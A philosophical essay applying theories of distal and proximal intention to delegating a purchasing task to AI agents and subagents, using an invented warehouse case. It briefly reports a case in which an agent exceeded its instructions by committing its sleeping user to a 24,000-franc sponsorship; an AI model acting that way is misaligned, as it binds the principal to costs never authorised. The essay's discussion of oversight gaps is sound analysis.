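# Distal and proximal intentions when AI agents choose the means

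## Intentions, plans and handing a task to an AI agent

In the philosophy of action, an intention is the state of being settled on doing something. A distal intention is for later, such as the intention to restock a warehouse over the coming months, while a proximal intention is for now, such as the intention to press a key. When one person does all the work, a distal intention normally gives way to a proximal one when it is time to act. Delegation complicates this because the person who settled on the aim may be elsewhere at that time. Delegation to an AI system complicates it further because the system may choose every step and may take more steps than anyone could follow.

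In an invented case, Mara, operations director of a wholesaler, tells an AI agent on Monday at 9:00 to keep the warehouse stocked with cartons this quarter for at most £40,000. On Thursday at 03:12, while Mara sleeps, a subagent (an AI agent that another agent has started) orders 6,000 cartons from a supplier named Kestrel at £1.90 each, £11,400 in all. Nothing has gone wrong, since the order is well under the limit and does what Mara asked. But with five suppliers and four order sizes that were suitable, twenty different orders would have satisfied her instruction, and Mara did not choose among them.

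An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a given goal over many steps, choosing and taking the actions itself. Mara is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent works. The wholesaler may be a principal too, since the cartons are for its warehouse and are bought with its money. The Kestrel order is a concrete act, with a date, a supplier, a quantity and a price, and Mara's instruction did not mention it.

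### Wanting, intending and doing intentionally

On Monday morning, Mara may want cheaper cartons, a new warehouse and the afternoon off without being about to do anything. Michael Bratman, the Stanford philosopher whose planning theory is the starting point for most later work, holds that even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because it need not involve any commitment to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that, on Bratman's account, this commitment means that an intention controls conduct, that the person tends to keep it without reopening the question, and that it serves as a starting point for working out means. So if Mara decides on Monday to get cartons for the warehouse, any further thought she gives the matter on Tuesday will probably be about how to get them.

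Intending also differs from wanting when goals conflict. Mara can want to fill the warehouse and want to spend nothing without being irrational. If she intended both while believing that she could not do both, Bratman would say that she had made a mistake. Some philosophers doubt that this demand for consistency is as strict as Bratman makes it, and a few think there is no such demand, but most agree that intending commits a person in a way that wanting does not.

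David Velleman, in a passage that Alonso (2017) quotes, says that an intention typically forms at the end of deliberation, where it settles the practical question and leaves nothing more to deliberate about. This fits a decision to press a key, but it fits Mara's decision only if "the practical question" means the one she was asking, which was whether to keep the warehouse in cartons and at what cost. She still had much to deliberate about, and twenty orders were still possible. Mara had an intention with open means, which settled what to achieve but not how to achieve it.

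The word "intention" is used in three ways. Mara has an intention for the future, to keep the warehouse stocked. She writes to the AI agent with the intention of getting cartons. And she writes the message intentionally, rather than by accident. Philosophers have debated for decades how the three are related. The orthodox view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats intention as a mental state and explains the other two in terms of it. A minority, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe and more recently Michael Thompson, deny that intention is a state. They hold that to intend something is already to be in the process of doing it, however little has happened so far. On that view, Mara has been engaged in keeping the warehouse stocked since 9:00 on Monday, even while asleep. Mistakes are a problem for this view. Someone who means to walk home by the shortest route but has taken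 a wrong turn still intends to take the shortest route, yet it is hard to say that they are in the process of taking it.

A person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Anscombe imagined a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he finds out that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping for his pay. He neither intends nor wishes to poison the people in the house, but he does so intentionally. A person can also do what they intended without doing it intentionally. For example, somebody who intends to skip breakfast might forget about breakfast altogether and so skip it.

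Both examples bear on Mara's case, but neither settles it. The breakfast example shows that a full warehouse on Friday would not by itself mean that Mara stocked it intentionally, because how the result came about also matters. The pump example does not show that Mara ordered from Kestrel intentionally without intending to, because her case differs from it. The man at the pump knows about the poison while he pumps, and he works the pump himself. At 03:12 Mara has never considered an order of 6,000 cartons from Kestrel, and somebody or something else is placing it. The man also intends to pump water, and the poisoning is a known consequence of carrying out that intention. Anyone who wants to treat the Kestrel order in the same way has to identify the intention that the order carries out and say whose it is.

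### Plans with gaps in them

People usually act on partial plans, which fix an end and leave some of the steps to be filled in as circumstances become clearer. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) says that such plans settle questions about the future, and so pose problems of means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. Mara's plan fits this description closely. Once she has decided to get cartons, she has to work out where to get them. The £40,000 ceiling filters the options, ruling out an order for £41,000 before anyone weighs its merits and leaving twenty possible orders.

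The parts of a plan form a hierarchy, with ends above means. If Mara had bought the cartons herself, her plan by Thursday might have been, from top to bottom: keep the warehouse supplied with cartons, place an order before the stock runs out, buy 6,000 from Kestrel, and fill in and send Kestrel's order form. Each part is how she would achieve the one above it and why she would do the one below it. At any point, Mara could have said what she was doing and why.

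A partial plan must eventually be filled in. Under Bratman's principle of means-end coherence, a person who intends an end, and believes that it will fail unless they also intend a certain means, must intend that means or give up the end. None of the twenty orders was individually necessary, so coherence could never have required Mara to intend the Kestrel order in particular. If she were buying by hand, it would have required her to settle on some order before the shelves were empty. She would then have chosen Kestrel over the other suppliers herself, and could probably say when and why. In the invented case, the plan gained the same lower steps, but Mara did not add them.

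### What an AI agent does with a goal

Agents like the one Mara uses exist, and the way they work explains how an order can be placed with so little involvement from the principal. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop in which it forms subgoals, picks tools such as web search or a connection to another company's software, checks the results and continues. In coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, according to *MS-Eval* (2026), a main agent splits a task into sub-tasks and hands them to subagents, several of which may run at once. Claude Code often starts subagents without being asked, and each returns only its result, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* documents a feature that lets a user save a prompt once and have it run hourly, nightly or weekly on Anthropic's machines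 while the user's laptop is closed, with no requests for approval during a run. The company offers the same scheduling for agents that its customers build themselves, according to Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, so the practice extends well beyond programming.

A subagent may have very little information about the person it is ultimately working for. In the system behind *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which translates mathematics into a form that a computer can check, a subagent cannot see the conversation of the agent that started it and acts only on the instructions, notes and files it receives. If Mara's agent works in the same way, the subagent that chose Kestrel for the carton order may never have received Mara's sentence, only a narrower instruction that the main agent wrote. Anthropic warns that messages and changes a routine makes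 through a user's linked accounts appear as the user's own. Kestrel's sales desk would then see an order from the wholesaler, perhaps with Mara's name at the bottom, and could not tell from it that she was asleep.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. It also distinguishes fine-grained requests from coarse ones. The coarser the request, the more of the task the recipient has to break down. "Order 6,000 cartons from Kestrel at £1.90" would have been fine-grained. Mara's request was coarse, which wasn't careless, because an agent is most useful when it can work out the details. A principal who specified every order would save little work by delegating.

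Coarse requests sometimes end badly, as in an example Yao takes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay it, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. In Yao's terms, the human controlled the "what" and the agent controlled the "how". The case closely resembles Mara's, and she was also asleep, but the Davos agent went beyond its instructions and the carton subagent did not. Mara's case is therefore harder for a theory of intention. Heyneman can say that he never intended a sponsorship because he asked for something else, whereas the Kestrel order is just the sort of thing Mara asked for.

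### One aim and millions of acts

Mara could have chosen a single carton order herself in a few minutes. A much larger task was the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can lead from a smooth start to infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI set roughly 10,000 AI agents on it, and they worked for about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. They proved that the equations can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on the way to the proof they sent one another 2.7 million messages, or about eight a second, and produced about 130 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model writes). No person chose the individual messages or could have read them all as they were sent.

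OpenAI's staff kept directing the work after they had stated the aim. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, asking some to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that result to build on. They also pooled the most useful ideas from the different groups and used them in new prompts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents both as autonomous and as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are right, because the agents chose the individual steps while the mathematicians directed the overall course. The overall course was also the subject of a later dispute, in which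 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had got its approach from work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work before its release.

The staff at OpenAI kept adding to their plan, and each time they could form a more specific intention than "solve the problem". Mara added nothing between Monday at 9:00 and Thursday at 03:12, so her case is purer in that respect, although it involves one order instead of millions of messages. Whatever she intends about the cartons at 03:12, she already intended on Monday morning, when no order existed and no supplier had been chosen.

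Does Mara ever have a proximal intention, and if so, what does she intend to do? Her action while awake was writing a message to an AI agent, and she was asleep when the order was placed.

A different question is whether Mara intends the Kestrel order. She could be asleep when it is placed and still intend it. If she had told the agent on Monday to buy 6,000 cartons from Kestrel at 03:12 on Thursday, she would have slept through that order too, yet hardly anyone would deny that she intended it. But she actually asked only for cartons, at a price, by whatever route the agent found. Is that enough for Mara, or the wholesaler, to intend the order when nobody who works there has heard of it?

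## Three things that "distal" and "proximal" can mean

Calling Mara's intention about the cartons only distal might mean that it is for later, that it belongs to planning and does not itself start any act, or that it leaves the means open. Philosophers have used "distal" and "proximal" for all three ideas, along with several older pairs of terms that many of them treat as roughly equivalent. The ideas are hard to tell apart in Mara's case because her intention on Monday morning seemed to fit all three.

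### Four pairs of terms

John Searle distinguished a "prior intention" from an "intention in action" in *Intentionality* (1983), partly to account for things people do without planning them. Elisabeth Pacherie repeats one of his examples in *The content of intentions* (2000). Someone sitting in a chair and thinking about a philosophical problem suddenly gets up and starts pacing. The pacing is an action, but the thinker didn't decide to pace beforehand. Searle held that every action has an intention in action, which causes the bodily movement and guides it until the action ends, but that only some actions also have a prior intention.

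The intention in action also helps explain a case of Donald Davidson's. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip and the man falls. The climber's wish caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. On Searle's view, this is because no intention in action caused him to loosen his grip.

Searle's two intentions differ in content as well as timing. A prior intention to raise an arm is about the whole action, and it succeeds only if it leads to an intention in action that makes the arm go up. The intention in action is about the movement alone. Searle added that the intention in action would be much more determinate, since it covers how the arm goes up and how fast. According to Pacherie, the philosopher Myles Brand's "prospective" and "immediate" intentions are very close to Searle's pair.

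In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) distinguished intentions by when the action is to happen. A person may intend to start a car later today, a "future-directed" intention, or to start it now, a "present-directed" one. Bratman treated this pair as the same as Searle's, but in the car example the second intention need not be more detailed than the first, or be about hand movements. Bratman also thought that a theory of intention should begin with the future-directed kind. It sounds odd to say that people turning the key intend to start the car, since they are already starting it.

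The terms "distal" and "proximal" come from Mele's *Springs of Action* (1992). *Folk psychology and proximal intentions* (Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary, 2021) defines them by time, and counts an intention to go on watching a film after thinking of stopping as proximal too. In 1992 Mele also described what a proximal intention does. When the time comes, it triggers whatever in the brain produces the movement, and then sustains the movement to the end. If there was already a distal intention, the proximal one takes over its content. For Mele, then, the two need not differ in detail, whereas Searle expected them to differ in any real situation. A reader who learns the distinction from Searle could easily read into Mele's "proximal" a level of detail that Mele never required.

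Bratman emphasizes the planning functions of intentions, which are to close deliberation, prompt reasoning about means, and help coordinate a person's activities with one another and with other people's. Pacherie (2006), in *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, lists four executive functions: starting the act, sustaining it, guiding it, and monitoring it to correct any deviations. The planning functions typically operate before the act begins and the executive functions once it begins, so it is tempting to assign them to two kinds of intention.

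### One intention that does both jobs

*Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present* (Brozzo 2021) attacks this division most directly. Brozzo uses the term "dual theories" for views on which a person who acts as planned has two intentions of different kinds. Suppose a member of an assembly resolves to vote for a motion and raises a hand a few minutes later. On a dual theory, the resolution is an intention for the future, and a second intention, for the present, joins it just before the hand moves. Brozzo argues that this second kind is either superfluous or badly defined.

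Suppose first that the two intentions have the same content. Someone intends to raise an arm in ten minutes, and ten minutes later would express that intention by saying "now". Brozzo holds that this is one intention in new words, just as "today is a beautiful day", said on Monday, and "yesterday was a beautiful day", said on Tuesday, express one thought. Once the person realizes that the ten minutes are up, the intention can start the movement, and as long as it lasts it can keep the arm in the air. Desires work similarly. Someone who wants to get to a three o'clock appointment sets off when they see that it is nearly three, and nobody thinks that a special executive desire has to appear then.

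McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, had already defended this view against Searle. A pedestrian on the kerb intends to cross when the light turns green. According to Searle, seeing the green light makes this intention start producing new ones aimed at the leg movements. McDowell thinks the original intention simply becomes an intention in action and is still about crossing the street. For this to happen, the pedestrian must not forget, change their mind or meet an obstacle, and must know that the time has come. While crossing, they must also keep track of how far they have left to go. If someone crosses on the spur of the moment, their intention begins as an intention in action, so McDowell's account can also deal with the pacing thinker.

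A person may know that the time to act has come and still not start. *On Not Getting Out of Bed* discusses someone who wakes up late, decides to get up at once and then lies there for a while out of laziness. The paper argues, against the philosopher John Broome, that this is possible. If it is, an intention can be for now without starting anything. A follower of Searle could say that the late riser lacks an intention in action. Brozzo could answer that an intention becomes fit to start the act when its time comes, but may still not start it. Both replies distinguish an intention's being for now from its starting the act.

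Other dual theories give the two intentions different contents and make the one for the present more detailed. Brozzo argues against these theories with an example from Brian O'Shaughnessy. On Monday a swimmer decides to swim the English Channel at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. The intention cannot lapse when the swimmer enters the water, because without it the swimmer would lose the motivation to go on and join friends in the boat. An intention formed for the future therefore still sustains the act in the middle of the Channel.

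The swimmer may also intend to use the breaststroke. Brozzo argues, from an example about travelling to a concert, that this is a second intention rather than a fuller version of the first. It has a planning role even during the swim. It settles which stroke to use, although unexpected tiredness could reopen the question. It also leads to further intentions about how to move the arms and limits what else the swimmer can sensibly decide to do. Both intentions therefore have a role in planning the action and in carrying it out.

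A reviewer asked Brozzo whether intentions with different contents might have different functions because of those contents. Brozzo replied that an intention's content affects what kind of planning it leads to, but not whether it leads to planning. Somebody who intends to keep walking north will look for the North Star, and somebody who intends to walk to Euston Station will look at a map, but both are working out means. If Brozzo is right, functions are still useful for describing an intention's role at a given moment, but they do not divide intentions into two kinds.

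### Detail can come early or late

Searle expected intentions to be more detailed when they are close to the act. Brozzo objects that people can add detail whenever they like. Someone editing an article may already intend to drink the particular cup of tea on the desk, even if the editing will take a while longer. People can also add detail in stages. The Channel swimmer might decide to go round an obstacle, and then decide to use the breaststroke to do it. The first intention is more detailed than the intention to swim the Channel but less detailed than the second. If detail is what distinguishes intentions for the present, there is no principled way to say whether the first intention qualifies.

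An intention also doesn't have to be detailed to get somebody moving. Brozzo's best example comes from Mele, who argues the other side. Wilma is standing at a bus stop when she sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window and feels certain that he will fall. She immediately starts running towards him, intending to save him, and works out the details as she runs. For at least a moment, she is settled on saving the baby but not on how. Her intention is proximal because it is for now and already has her running, even though it leaves the means open.

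Wilma has fixed at least one of the means, which is to run towards the baby, so openness is a matter of degree. But running towards him still leaves open many different ways of rescuing him. Brozzo adds a calmer case, in which Wilma decides to go grocery shopping and leaves the house before choosing a route or even a shop.

Brozzo replaces the two kinds of intention with a single kind, arranged in a hierarchy like the parts of a plan. An intention to do A stands above an intention to do B if and only if one can do A by doing B. Brozzo develops this rule from an idea of Anscombe's. From highest to lowest, a party guest's intentions might be to have a drink, to drink champagne, and to pick up a glass from a waiter's tray. Higher intentions motivate lower ones and limit what they can be. The intention to have a drink could lead to an intention to drink champagne, but not to an intention to eat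 a canapé.

An intention's place in the hierarchy depends only on its content, not on when the person formed it or how long it lasted. Those two facts determine whether the intention was present to start the act and sustain it to the end.

By this rule, an intention to order 6,000 cartons from Kestrel would rank below Mara's intention to keep the warehouse stocked, as would an intention to place any of the other nineteen suitable orders. But we cannot tell from the rule whether Mara has any of these intentions. Brozzo writes about how one person plans and performs a bodily action, and does not discuss delegation.

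### What defenders of two kinds can reply

One reply comes from Pacherie, who argued in 2000 that no amount of added detail would turn a prior intention into an intention in action, because the two represent the action in different ways. A prior intention uses concepts, such as the concept of raising one's arm, which fits a fast movement as well as a slow one. An intention in action represents the movement in a finer-grained form that needs no concepts. Pacherie compares this with looking at a range of mountains. A person may believe that some are rounded and some jagged, but they see shapes far more specific than those two words describe.

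Pacherie supports this with research on brain damage. One patient could not recognize objects but could reach for them accurately and shape her hand to fit them. Damage to a different pathway impairs reaching and grasping but leaves people able to recognize objects. Pacherie accepts that the two systems are not fully separate. Picking a red apple from among green ones, for example, requires information about colour from the recognition system.

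This is good evidence that the brain represents actions in more than one way, but weaker evidence for two kinds of intention, since the finer-grained representations might be part of the process that carries out intentions. Brozzo's grocery shopper also seems to set off with an intention that doesn't specify particular objects or movements. The reply is of limited use for delegation anyway, because although Mara moved her fingers to type her message on Monday, nobody had to move a hand for the Kestrel order at 03:12.

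Another reply is that intentions for the present do a job that earlier ones cannot. Pacherie's 2006 paper, which divides intentions into three levels, describes this job as anchoring a plan in the situation. Someone who decided days ago to go to the hairdresser has to think on the day about taking this bus, getting off at that stop and pushing this door. The person must also keep the action under rational control, which includes watching for side effects. Pacherie imagines wanting to surprise a friend by arriving on time for once, finding that this would mean speeding through crowded streets, and giving up the idea.

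Brozzo could accept all of this and say that these are lower intentions in the hierarchy, which the person happened to form late. The grocery example shows that people can set out before forming them, but not that they can arrive without forming them, because a shopper eventually has to go into a particular shop. Pacherie therefore seems right that somebody has to do the anchoring, and Brozzo seems right that this does not take a special kind of intention. Little seems to depend on which of them is right when one person does everything. Who or what does the anchoring matters more when the task is delegated, and on Thursday the subagent did it by settling on Kestrel and on 6,000 cartons.

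Both sides in this dispute accept that people have intentions about what to do now. But Herdova (2024), in *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, disagrees with Mele about whether every intentional act needs such an intention.

### Time against detail

Time and detail are independent of each other, so there are four possible combinations, and all four occur.

| | Means open | Means fixed |
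|---|---|---|
| **For later** | Mara on Monday, intending to keep the warehouse stocked with cartons this quarter for at most £40,000 | Mara in a variant of the case, telling the agent on Monday to buy 6,000 cartons from Kestrel at 03:12 on Thursday |
| **For now** | Wilma, running to save the baby before she knows how | A buyer filling in Kestrel's order form for 6,000 cartons |

Mara's actual instruction belongs in the top left. People who carry out their own plans usually move from there to the bottom right, which is probably why time and detail are so easy to confuse. The other two combinations are less common, but they show whether an argument depends on time or on detail.

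The table makes the distinctions look sharper than they are. Mara did fix a few things, including the £40,000 ceiling, and even an order for 6,000 cartons from Kestrel may leave open which lorry brings them. "Fixed" here means specified closely enough to pick out one order from the twenty.

The line between now and later is also blurred. Bratman points out that even starting a car now takes a little time, so the intention to do it reaches slightly into the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe saw no sharp difference between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" when people use them to explain what they are doing. Someone beating eggs could say either "I'm making a cake" or "I'm going to make a cake". Mara's intention covers a whole quarter, so part of it may already have been about the present on Monday. But the Kestrel order was still 66 hours and 12 minutes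 away, far enough to count as later on any view of where the line falls.

### What "only distal" would mean for Mara

Suppose somebody says that Mara has only distal aims and that the AI agents do the rest. If "distal" is about time, the claim means that at 03:12 on Thursday Mara does not intend to do anything right then. The claim would be false if she were awake and typing "get some cartons now", even though she would still be letting the agent choose the supplier and the quantity.

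If "distal" is about function, calling Mara's intention distal means that it serves only in planning and neither starts nor sustains any act. The Channel swimmer would stop swimming without the intention to swim the Channel. But if Mara had lost all interest in cartons on Wednesday night and told nobody, the subagent would still have placed the order at 03:12. Her intention therefore does not sustain the order as the swimmer's intention sustains the swimming. It is less clear whether her intention started anything, since it led her to write the message that set the agent to work.

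If "distal" is about detail, the claim is that Mara left the means open. That is true, and it would still be true if she had watched the agent work all night.

Confusing these claims leads to bad arguments. Mara's instruction was open, but that does not show that she had no proximal intention, because Wilma's intention is also open and Wilma is already acting on it. Nor does Mara's being asleep show that she did not intend the Kestrel order. She could have specified the order on Monday, been asleep when it was placed, and still have intended it.

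From here on, "distal" and "proximal" refer only to time, and "proximal" covers continuing an action as well as starting one. Neither word implies that the means are open or fixed, or that an intention has particular functions. On Monday, Mara had a distal intention with open means. On McDowell's account, it could have become proximal on Thursday without gaining any detail, if Mara still had it and knew that the time to order had come. But at 03:12 she was asleep, and had left the agent to decide when to order.

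## How a general aim becomes a particular act

If Mara bought the cartons herself, then between Monday's decision and the order reaching Kestrel she would have to remember the aim, notice that stock was running low, compare suppliers, settle on a quantity, fill in the form and stop if something looked wrong. In the invented case, most of this happens without her. Starting with one person who does everything helps show which parts Mara keeps and which drop out altogether.

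### Filling in a plan

In Bratman's (1987) planning theory, intentions are elements of partial plans. Plans are partial because people have limited time and attention. On Monday Mara had no reason to choose a supplier for an order she might not need for weeks, and prices could change in the meantime.

A person must fill in such a plan as time goes by. According to Bratman, the sub-plans must be at least as extensive as the person believes they need to be by that point, so means-end coherence requires more detail as the deadline approaches. On Monday, when the shelves were full, Mara could coherently have had no idea where the next cartons would come from. If she were buying by hand, with two days' stock left and suppliers who take two days to deliver, coherence would require her to have some idea.

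Brian Hedden argues that the requirements of rationality apply only to a person's state of mind at a single moment. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) replies that at least one, the requirement to fill in the details of a partial plan, applies over time. On Hedden's view, we can judge whether Mara is rational just by checking whether her intentions and beliefs fit together at any given moment. If there is also a requirement over time, she might fail it by adding no detail to her plan between Monday and Thursday.

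### Pacherie's three levels

Bratman's theory covers planning in more detail than what happens once a person starts to move. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, read Bratman as holding that, when the time comes, a present-directed intention replaces the future-directed one and controls the act alone. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, had already rejected the idea that one intention replaces the other. In Pacherie's model, distal, proximal and motor intentions (D-, P- and M-intentions) can all control an act at the same time. These levels differ in what they represent and control, as well as in time.

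A D-intention describes an action in concepts, and a person can form one far from the situation in which they will act, even years before. Until the act begins, the D-intention has the planning role that Bratman described. Once the act is under way, it also provides what Pacherie calls rational control. The person makes sure that each step of the plan has succeeded before starting the next, and changes the plan if it hasn't. They also watch for side effects, and correct or abandon the act if these are bad enough. In this way, they keep checking whether the act still fits the reasons they had for it, their values and their general policies.

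A P-intention anchors the plan in the situation. The person has to decide to start now, and also take in what is in front of them and turn "an order from some supplier" into "this order, on this form". The P-intention then controls the immediate goal, given the situation as the person currently perceives it. It can work only as fast as conscious perception and thought, so a tennis player returning a serve has little chance to deliberate.

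M-intentions control the movements themselves. People grip a cup differently depending on whether they are going to drink from it or turn it upside down. This level is fast, and the levels above do not fully control it. In one experiment that Pacherie describes, people pointed at a green target. If it jumped, they had to follow it, but if it changed colour, they had to stop, even if it also jumped. When it did both, there was a window of roughly 200 to 290 milliseconds in which their hands still followed the target.

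Suppose Mara is filling in Kestrel's form herself. At the motor level, her finger adjusts as it nears a key. At the P-level, she sees that she has typed 60,000 instead of 6,000 and deletes a zero. Then she remembers that the warehouse closes for repairs the week of the delivery, and she abandons the order, although nothing on the form is wrong. That last correction needs the D-intention, because only the wider plan makes the delivery date a problem.

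Pacherie allows that some acts do not involve all three levels. People decide some things on the spot, and routine acts can begin at the motor level and come under a P-intention only when the person notices what they are doing and decides to carry on. Brozzo argues against dividing intentions for the future from intentions for the present, and could redescribe the upper two levels as higher and lower intentions in a single hierarchy. On either account, a person acting alone has to do both the anchoring and the checking.

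### How much the higher level settles

The three-level account doesn't specify how far an intention at one level fixes the content of the intention below it. On a determination view, the content of the higher intention, together with background conditions, is enough to produce one particular content at the lower level. On a biasing view, the higher intention favours a range of contents, and perception and context narrow that range to one.

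The philosopher Daniel Burnston defends biasing. In Mylopoulos and Pacherie's account of his argument, someone who intends to pick up the cup in front of them needs a type of grip, an amount of force, and a direction and angle of movement, all of which depend on the cup's size, shape, position and material. The intention contains none of these values, so lower-level processes must supply them. Adding detail to the intention does not help much. In *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, Burnston points out that "grasp the ice cream cone" is more specific than "grasp the ice cream" but still fits many movements, and the hand can make only one of them.

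Burnston compares the role of an intention to that of a shopping list. A list with "butter" on it directs a shopper to the right shelf but doesn't specify which packet to take.

Some of the evidence for biasing comes from experiments in which people had to start reaching before they knew which of several targets was correct. Their hands set off towards the average position of the targets, which suggests that the brain had prepared several reaches in parallel. This supports Burnston's picture of possible actions competing. It is weaker evidence about how much an intention settles, since the participants did not yet know which target to reach for. A study that Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe comes closer to showing a bias. It used two familiar brands of matchbox, one 25% larger than the other, and replicas of each brand in the other's size. People opened their hands wider for a shrunken box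 of the larger brand than for an ordinary box of the smaller brand, although the two were the same size. Their knowledge of the brand influenced their grip without determining it.

Few people, if any, seem to hold a pure determination view, on which an intention specifies the whole movement. Burnston attributes one to Mylopoulos and Pacherie, but they reply that an intention activates a general pattern of movement with open settings, which attention and context then fill in. Burnston objects that someone who picks up a cup acts on a particular cup, so there will always be a gap between the general pattern and the movement the person makes. Both sides agree that the intention to pick up a cup leaves some of the movement unspecified.

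The cup argument is about the lowest step, from a P-intention to a movement. Mara's instruction leaves a gap higher up, at the choice of supplier and quantity. Her aim and her £40,000 ceiling ruled out many orders, but did not bias the choice among the twenty suitable ones towards Kestrel's or any other. Adding "use suppliers we know, where possible" would have biased the choice, and naming Kestrel, the quantity and the time would have determined the order.

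The cases also differ in where the narrowing happens. When a person picks up a cup, the processes that shape the hand to fit it are the person's own, and the person is usually watching. In the carton case, software fills in the details while Mara is in bed and not watching.

### Where the AI agent takes over

The table shows who or what performs each function in Pacherie's model when Mara buys something herself and when she delegates. It leaves open whether an AI agent that performs a function has an intention of its own.

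| Function | Buying by hand | The Kestrel order |
|---|---|---|
| Settling on the end | Mara | Mara, on Monday at 9:00 |
| Working out the means | Mara | Mara decides to use an AI agent and sets the ceiling; the software does the rest |
| Keeping the aim until it is time to act | Mara's memory | The agent's stored instruction |
| Deciding that the time has come | Mara | The software |
| Anchoring the plan in the situation | Mara | The subagent, by settling on Kestrel, 6,000 cartons and £1.90 |
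| Controlling the immediate step | Mara, looking at the form | The subagent |
| Controlling bodily movement | Mara's motor system | Nobody, since no body moves |
| Checking the act against Mara's reasons and other plans | Mara | Nobody, beyond what the instruction covers |

Mara keeps the top row and part of the next, and most of the other rows pass to the software. Shepherd (2017) notes in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* that when people act with their own bodies, the intention has to continue to sustain the act. In the carton case, the stored instruction has to continue instead. If somebody had deleted it on Wednesday, there would have been no order at 03:12, even if Mara still wanted cartons.

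The missing movement matters less than it may seem to, because nobody thinks an order is more Mara's own if she presses the key. But Pacherie's definitions require movement. An action in the minimal sense is a bodily movement together with the M-intention that causes and guides it, and an intentional action also needs a P-intention that causes and guides both. If we apply these definitions strictly, Mara's typing on Monday was an intentional action and the Kestrel order was not her action. This is a reason to use the model cautiously here. Pacherie designed it to explain how people control their own bodies, and a definition suited to that purpose cannot show that nobody acts through others.

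The bottom row shows the most serious loss. Suppose that on Wednesday evening Mara agreed with the wholesaler's largest customer to switch to reusable crates. If she were buying by hand on Thursday, she would probably remember this and order far fewer cartons, or none. A subagent that has received only a narrower instruction about cartons cannot take the agreement into account. It can confirm that the price is right and that Kestrel has accepted the order, and it can avoid ordering twice, but it would still buy cartons that the wholesaler no longer needs.

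Tomašev and colleagues discuss a similar danger using the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organizations for the range of instructions that a recipient carries out without critical thought. When an agent delegates to another agent, which may delegate again, a small mismatch with what the person wanted can pass down the whole chain because each recipient treats its own instruction as unobjectionable. Tomašev and colleagues propose building agents that can recognize when an apparently safe request is ambiguous in context and then question it or ask a human to confirm it. This would restore some of the missing control in Mara's case, but the agent would have to wake her or wait until morning.

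Mara also did some of the checking in advance when she set the ceiling, and on Thursday morning she may read the order and cancel it. The pointing experiment shows that even a person acting alone does not have complete control at every moment. The gap in control lasted a fraction of a second in that experiment, but Mara's lasts until she wakes up and looks at the order.

### Coherence without choosing the means

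Mara added nothing to her plan after Monday morning. She is still coherent by Bratman's measure, as long as she believes that the agent will do the job. She intended a means, setting an AI agent to work, and given that belief she does not think her plan needs anything more from her. People meet the requirement the same way when they hand their tax returns to an accountant. Someone who intended to keep the warehouse stocked but merely hoped that cartons would turn up would not meet it.

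Mara can lose this coherence without doing anything, though. If she learned on Wednesday that the agent had lost access to the wholesaler's account, she would have to restore access, order the cartons some other way or give up the aim. Pacherie observes that every D-intention involves some faith, because people must trust themselves to adapt the plan when the time comes. Mara trusts the agent to do this instead, so whether her trust is justified depends much more on the agent's reliability than on her own memory or willpower.

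*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* argues that there is a requirement to fill in plans over time. If there is, people plausibly only have to make sure that somebody or something fills in the plan in time. If they had to do it themselves, anyone who left the details to an accountant would be irrational, which is hard to believe. Mara met the more plausible requirement on Monday at 9:00, when she made sure that her plan would be filled in.

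Delegating already satisfies the requirement, so we cannot infer from Mara's rationality that she intends the Kestrel order or any other particular order.

### The proximity scale

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the distinction between distal and proximal intentions to partly self-driving cars. It starts from "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics argued that having a human somewhere in the chain of decisions might not be enough. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had proposed two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to appreciate their responsibility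 for what it does.

To make tracking usable in design, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to steer right influences it closely, the plan to drive home less closely, and a society's laws and norms less closely still. Several reasons can explain the same turn of the wheel. The driver may be turning right to leave the motorway, get home, have an early night and do well at work the next day. Similarly, the Kestrel order may serve to refill the shelves, keep the warehouse supplied all quarter and keep the wholesaler in business.

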